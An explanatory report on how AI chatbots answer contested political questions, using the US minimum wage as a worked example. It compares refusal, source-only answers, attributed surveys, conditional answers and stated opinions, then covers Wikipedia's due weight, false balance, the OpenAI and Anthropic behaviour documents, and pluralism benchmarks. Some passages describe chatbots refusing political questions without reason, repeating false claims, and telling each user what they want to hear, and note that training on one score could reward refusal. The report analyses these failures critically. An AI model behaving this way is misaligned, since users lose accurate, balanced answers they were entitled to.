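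Few figures have been published since then. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026, less often than in August 2025 but about as often as in June 2025. NewsGuard repeated the audit in May 2026, but its announcement (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026) gives no headline rate, and readers have to request the full report. In the NPR test that July, chatbots failed to debunk about a quarter of the false stories. That figure isn't directly comparable with NewsGuard's, because NPR tested fewer chatbots and counted muddled answers as failures even when they didn't repeat the falsehood.

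## Answering contested and opinion-laden questions

All 15 stories in NPR's test were false, so a chatbot could pass by explaining why. Many questions have no answer of that kind. A contested question is one on which informed people disagree, and they can do so for four reasons:

- The evidence is incomplete. Nobody has the data that would settle the question, often because it is about the future.
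- Experts read the evidence differently. The data exist, but researchers trust different methods or comparisons.
- People have different values. They can accept all the same facts and still want different things.
- The words are unclear. Two people may seem to disagree only because they use a word in different senses.

New data can fill gaps in the evidence and sometimes help experts agree, but they can't settle a conflict of values. In a dispute over words, defining the terms helps more than data. Political questions usually involve several of these problems at once, so a model has to separate them before it can answer well.

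### Is the minimum wage too low?

This question involves all four, but part of it is easy to answer. The US federal minimum wage rose to $7.25 an hour in July 2009 and was still at that level in 2025. Consumer prices rose by about half over that period, so the wage bought about a third less (1/1.5 ≈ 0.67).

The effect of a future increase is harder to establish. In 2019 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses proposed laws for Congress, gave a middle estimate of 1.3 million jobs lost if the federal minimum wage rose to $15 by 2025, with a two-thirds chance that the loss would be between roughly zero and 3.7 million. An answer that gives only the 1.3 million figure reports the source accurately but omits most of what the CBO said about its uncertainty.

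Economists also disagree about the effects of past minimum wage increases. David Neumark and Peter Shirley reviewed US studies in 2022 and found that about 79% of the preferred estimates pointed to job losses. Arindrajit Dube reviewed research from several countries for the British government in 2019 and concluded that minimum wages had a "very muted effect" on employment. Both could be right, because most increases could reduce employment slightly. The underlying dispute is about method, such as whether to compare a state that raised its minimum wage with its neighbours or with the whole country.

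People who accept the CBO's figures can still disagree about the $15 minimum because their values differ. The same report estimated that it would lift 1.3 million people out of poverty, and its middle estimate of job losses was also 1.3 million. Some people would accept that tradeoff and others would not, and no further study could show which of them is right.

"Too low" needs a comparison. The wage may be too low to match its buying power in 2009, cover rent in a particular city, or maximise the total earnings of low-paid workers. "The minimum wage" is also ambiguous, since about 30 states set a higher one than the federal government.

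| Part of the question | Why people disagree | What sources can do |
|---|---|---|
| Does it buy less than in 2009? | They hardly do | Settle it |
| How many jobs would a $15 minimum cost? | Incomplete evidence | Give a range |
| Did past increases cost many jobs? | Conflicting expert readings | Report each reading and its method |
| Is higher pay for many worth lost jobs for some? | Conflicting values | Report who holds which view |
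| Too low compared with what? | Unclear words | List the possible meanings |

The division isn't perfectly clean, because some terms, such as "a living wage" and "cruel", are both descriptive and evaluative. But it is clean enough to show that it would make no sense to mark the whole question "correct" or "incorrect".

### Five ways to answer

A model that refuses to answer a contested question makes no false claims and expresses no opinions, and if it refuses both sides equally, it treats them alike. But it also withholds the parts of the answer that sources can settle. Under OpenAI's rubric, a political refusal without a valid reason is a form of bias. As with any restricted system, the harm from refusing depends on where the user looks for an answer instead.

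A model can report only what its designated sources contain. If the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is the only source, the answer will consist of estimates about jobs, pay and poverty. These are all easy to check, but the choice of subject still slants the answer. It will omit the argument that anyone working full time has a right to a decent income, because the CBO doesn't assess that argument.

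The third option is to survey the views and attribute each one. Attributing every opinion lets the answer cover values without becoming subjective. But the answer also contains more claims, so there are more chances for error, including about who holds which view. The model still has to choose how many views to include and how much space to give each.

A conditional answer explains how the conclusion depends on the user's values. For example, it might say, "If you care most about the total pay of low-wage workers, the evidence gives some support to an increase. If you care most about avoiding job losses, it gives you a reason for caution." This is often the most useful way to handle a conflict of values, because it shows the user what the disagreement depends on. But conditional answers are awkward to grade, because a program that splits answers into claims could drop the "if" and leave only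 the recommendation. The choice of conditions can also be slanted, for instance if an answer mentions workers and employers but leaves out customers, who may pay higher prices.

The model can also state an opinion, such as "Yes, it is too low." People often ask for one, and readers can discount an open opinion more easily than one that shows only in what the answer emphasizes. But unlike a columnist, who is one voice among many, a popular chatbot could repeat the same view to millions of people who never see the others.

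| Response | Factuality | Subjectivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No errors, but no correct claims | None | Equal if it refuses both sides, but a rubric may penalise it |
| Designated sources only | High factual precision | Low, if opinions keep their attribution | Any slant the sources share |
| Attributed survey | More claims that could be wrong | Low | Depends on which views get space |
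| Conditional answer | Conditions are hard to check | Low, if the grader keeps the "if" | Depends on which values it lists |
| Stated opinion | Little change if the checker skips opinions | High | High on most rubrics |

An answer can improve on one score while getting worse on another. Suppose a model writes an answer with eight claims from the CBO report, all supported, that covers one of the four main views on the minimum wage. It then rewrites the answer to cover all four views, with 14 of its 16 claims supported. Factual precision falls from 100% to 87.5%, while coverage of the views rises from 25% to 100%. If the model then adds "On balance, it should go up", a checker that skips opinions still gives a score of 87.5%, but the answer has become more subjective and favours one side. Refusing to answer would remove both the errors and the opinion.

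If a developer trained a model on only one of these scores, rewarding factual precision would favour the short answer from one source, and penalising subjective sentences would favour refusal. The best answer to the minimum-wage question probably combines several policies by stating the change in buying power plainly, giving the CBO's range, attributing the economists' readings, and using conditional statements for the conflict of values.

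### Wikipedia's rule of due weight

An attributed survey of views needs a rule for how much space to give each one, and Wikipedia has the best-known rule. Its "neutral point of view" policy requires articles to represent the significant views that reliable sources have published, "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". Under the policy, editors should not state opinions or seriously contested claims as facts, or present undisputed facts as someone's opinion.

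Due weight means giving each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, however popular it is with editors or the public. An old rule of thumb from Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales is that an editor should be able to support a majority view from standard reference works, and to name prominent supporters of a significant minority view. A view held by an extremely small minority doesn't belong in the main article, which is why the article on the Earth has no section arguing that it is flat.

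Someone must choose the reliable sources before the rule can work, because the choice of sources determines the proportions. Suppose a search on minimum wages and jobs finds 20 journal articles, 15 reports from business-funded institutes and 15 from union-funded ones. Suppose also that 12 of the journal articles, one of the business-funded reports and 14 of the union-funded reports find little or no job loss, and the rest find a clear loss.

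| Sources accepted as reliable | Little or no loss | Clear loss |
|---|---|---|
| Journals only | 60% | 40% |
| Journals and business-funded institutes | 37% | 63% |
| Journals and union-funded institutes | 74% | 26% |
| All three | 54% | 46% |

An editor could apply due weight perfectly to each row of this table and write a different article each time. So the circularity problem applies to the balance of an answer as well as to its facts. Counting sources is also harder for a model with web search than for an editor, because many of the pages it finds may be copies of one another.

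### False balance and entrenched opinion

Giving every view equal space can badly mislead people about the evidence, although it would avoid the need to weigh sources. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004) examined 636 articles on global warming published in four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that it is natural. Even if every article quoted everyone accurately, a reader would have come away thinking that climate scientists were evenly divided, which they were not.

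False balance is a strong objection to the symmetrical answers that some bias tests reward. One reply is that people can apply "the evidence is settled" to questions where it isn't true. Strong evidence that humans are warming the planet doesn't show that a carbon tax is better than subsidies for solar power. A model that presented only the tax because "the science is clear" would be treating a disagreement about values, and partly about evidence, as a matter of fact. The remedy is to apply the objection separately to each part of a question.

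Weighting by sources also has critics, who argue that it entrenches established opinion. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium caused many stomach ulcers, when most doctors blamed acid and stress. A due-weight answer in 1984 would have given their proposal a sentence at most, but they received a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2005. Weighting by sources also gives little space to the views of groups that publish little. If few low-paid workers write for journals or newspapers, their views on the minimum wage will have little prominence in the sources, however many such workers there are.

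Defenders of proportional weighting can answer that nobody knows in advance which minority view will win. If one in 20 eventually does, equal treatment gives the other 19 too much credit. A brief mention is also better than none, since it lets an interested reader look further, and the weights shift once the sources change. These replies are good for an encyclopedia but somewhat weaker for AI models, because the journalists and researchers who write new sources increasingly use models to read existing ones. If a model gives a new idea very little space, fewer of them may hear of it, and the sources may then change more slowly.

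None of the replies works for disputes over values. Source weighting is a sensible rule for disputes over evidence, because agreement among most medical journals about ulcers is evidence about ulcers. But if most economics journals prefer efficiency to equality, that is evidence only about economists. Source weighting is therefore a poor rule for disputes over values, where the number of people who hold a view, or the quality of its best arguments, seems at least as relevant.

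### The instructions of OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies publish a document describing how their models should behave, and train the models to follow it. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, last revised on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what they might like to hear.

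OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) distinguishes two kinds of default. Hints in a conversation are enough to change a model's tone or format, but only explicit instructions can override its defaults of truthfulness and objectivity. The aim is to make any change of stance visible to the user. Someone who asks for the best case for a higher minimum wage should get it, while someone who merely mentions belonging to a union should get the same balanced answer as anyone else.

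Models have not always behaved like this. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, stating the user's politics was enough to shift the answers. The revised Spec also has a new section on memory and other context. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that the model must distinguish what a user said from what it has inferred. In a conditional answer, the model can therefore use a priority the user has stated, but shouldn't guess one from old conversations and then present the matching conclusion as the user's own.

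OpenAI also restricts itself by promising never to use its system messages in products such as ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. This promise is one of the Spec's "red-line principles". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found those principles unchanged.

He also considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the earlier wording is probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI means by objectivity. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) required a model facing several perspectives to describe the significant ones fairly, particularly those supported by reliable sources, and to give each attention in proportion to its support. This is similar to Wikipedia's due weight policy, but without a public list of sources or a procedure for arguing about them. Where one side had much stronger support, the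 Spec required the model to answer clearly without hedging.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) announced a commitment to intellectual freedom. McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes a passage from that version of the Model Spec which treats refusing to discuss a topic as an agenda in itself.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions, choose neutral over loaded terms, and generally not volunteer its own political opinions, much as a professional who deals with the public would not. It should be willing to make the best case for most positions on request, and it may openly decline to say what it thinks. Balance should not come at the expense of accuracy, so Claude should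 state clear evidence plainly even when some people find it unwelcome. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes the goal for political topics as "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced responses".

On the minimum wage, the two documents would probably lead to similar answers. Both favour surveying views with attribution, allow one-sided writing on request, and discourage unprompted opinions. They differ more in how they are meant to work. OpenAI writes its Spec mainly for people, so that outsiders can tell whether a behaviour is intended, and gives each rule a level of authority. Anthropic writes its constitution mainly for Claude, and treats it as the final authority on what Claude should be like. Mowshowitz describes this as a contrast between rules of action and an emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened it.

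Rules are easier to audit than judgement. A tester can check whether a model changed its stance without an explicit request, but would find it harder to check whether it was as fair as a good mediator. Judgement may do better on questions that no rule anticipated, such as a new dispute in which nobody yet knows which sources to trust. OpenAI seems to be moving some way towards judgement. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives good judgement in situations that instructions don't address as a reason for the revision.

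Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described. OpenAI has published test scenarios to track the gap. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck.

### Measuring which views an answer covers

Paired prompts and rubrics can detect unequal treatment, but they don't measure how many of the existing views an answer includes, which requires a list of those views. DebateQA, a 2024 benchmark, has 2,941 debatable questions, each with several human-checked partial answers that argue from different perspectives. Its two scores measure whether a model acknowledges that a question is disputed and how fully its answer covers the listed perspectives. Most of the 12 models in the original test were good at recognising a dispute, but they varied much more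 in how well they covered the perspectives.

What a model's answer covers depends partly on which evidence influences it. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein collected yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with real web pages arguing for each answer. They showed models pages that disagreed and recorded which side each model took. The models relied heavily on how closely a page's text matched the question and largely ignored features that people care about, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. These models are now old, and the later ones that Schuster and colleagues tested did respond to a source's name. The finding is still a useful warning, because anyone can make a page match a question more closely without improving its evidence.

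Making a model answer yes or no also hides whether it would have presented both sides. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) uses a model to label open-ended answers "yes", "no", "both" or "other". This is simple and cheap, but an answer with nine sentences for one side and one for the other could still count as "both".

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, describes several ways for a model to serve people who disagree. The Overton window is the range of views that a society treats as reasonable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers in that window, either as a set or combined in one response. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish this from a model that adopts a particular perspective on request, and from one that gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. They warn that the window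 is hard to define, and that a badly defined one can lead to false balance.

A 2025 benchmark by Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues measures Overton pluralism by asking people whether an answer represents them. About 1,200 Americans gave their own views on 60 questions and rated answers from eight models. The researchers grouped people with similar views and calculated the share of groups that each model represented. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 would mean that every group was represented. The team also built an automated version in which a model predicts the ratings. The resulting ranking of models correlated at 0.88 with the ranking from human ratings.

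Suppose four groups with different views on the minimum wage rate an answer from 1 to 5, and their average ratings are 4.4, 4.1, 3.2 and 2.0. If a group counts as represented when its average is at least 4, the answer scores 2/4, or 0.50. If the first two groups make up 80% of the public, weighting by size would raise the score to 0.80. An unweighted score counts small groups as much as large ones, but it also depends on how finely the researchers divide people up.

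The low scores may partly reflect how the question is asked. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the automated grader estimates whether the entire response represents one person's view, which often favours an answer that takes a side. For example, if two groups are the same size, a one-sided answer might get a 5 from its supporters and a 1 from its opponents, while an answer that covers both views fairly gets 3.5 from each group. With a cut-off of 4, the one-sided answer scores 0.50 and the fair one scores zero.

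The 2026 paper therefore changes the grader's question to whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's own. The fair survey could then score 1. The change makes sense, though it suits a paper whose models are trained to present many perspectives. It also creates the opposite weakness, since a slanted answer could pass by adding one clear sentence for each neglected group. The grader isn't asked about space, tone or order.

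A model could also raise its coverage by listing every view it can think of. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a second measure, validity, to catch this:

- coverage = views in both the answer and the reference set / all views in the reference set
- validity = views in both the answer and the reference set / all views in the answer

The reference set contains the views that people support or regard as defensible. If it has five views on the minimum wage, and an answer presents eight, four of which match, coverage is 4/5 = 0.80 and validity is 4/8 = 0.50. These are recall and precision applied to views instead of claims. Both require a rule for what counts as a match, since "raise it to $12" and "raise it to $15" could be one view or two. According to the paper, anyone using such a benchmark should check who supplied the views, and the reference set could differ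 between groups.

Despite its name, validity doesn't prevent false balance. If many people believe that the minimum wage has doubled since 2009, that belief could be in the reference set, and an answer would score higher for including it. Overton measures take their list of views from people, whereas due weight takes it from reliable sources. An answer could therefore do well on one and badly on the other, especially on questions where public and expert opinion are far apart. It would make sense to use sources for the parts of a question that evidence can settle, and people's views for the parts that depend on values.

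### Approximating neutrality

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue that a model can't be neutral, partly because neutrality is subjective. People with different politics disagree about which words are loaded and which views deserve a hearing, so an answer that looks neutral to one of them will look slanted to another. Bias can also enter at every stage, through developers' choices of training data and methods, raters' preferences, and users' own assumptions. Fisher and colleagues add that complete neutrality would not always be desirable.

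Some answers are still more slanted than others. Fisher and colleagues cite the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and conclude that developers should try to approximate it.

Developers can make progress against large slants even when people disagree about where the neutral point is. Suppose answers lie on a line from 0 to 10, and reasonable people place the neutral point anywhere between 4 and 6. They will disagree about whether an answer at 4.5 or one at 5.5 is more neutral, but all of them will agree that an answer at 7 is more neutral than one at 9. Developers should therefore expect disputes to become harder to resolve as the slants get smaller.

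Fisher and colleagues describe eight techniques at three levels: a single response, a whole system, and all the models that people use.

| Level | Technique | On the minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Refusal | Declines the question |
| Response | Avoidance | Replies in general terms without taking a position |
| Response | Reasonable pluralism | Presents the reasonable views |
| Response | Output transparency | Takes a side and labels the answer as one-sided |
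| System | Uniform neutrality | Handles requests from both sides by the same rule |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Matches each user's own leaning |
| System | System transparency | Comes with a public account of the model's known leanings |
| All models | Neutrality through diversity | Is one of many models with different leanings |

The techniques can conflict. Reflective neutrality treats left and right equally because it agrees with each, but OpenAI rules out this approach by telling its models not to infer a perspective from what users want to hear. A reflectively neutral model would tell a shop owner that the minimum wage is high enough and a shop assistant that it is too low. Uniform neutrality fits paired prompts well, although a model can satisfy it by refusing to answer anyone.

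Transparency requires the fewest assumptions about where the centre is, because developers only have to disclose a slant. They still have to measure it against some baseline first, and a notice on a website helps only the people who read it.

Diversity among models would make any one model's neutrality matter less, as it does with newspapers. Grok's deviations in the Swedish study suggest that some of this diversity already exists. But this would work only if most people consulted more than one model. Those who chose the model that agreed with them would hear less of the other side than they would from a model that surveys the range of views.
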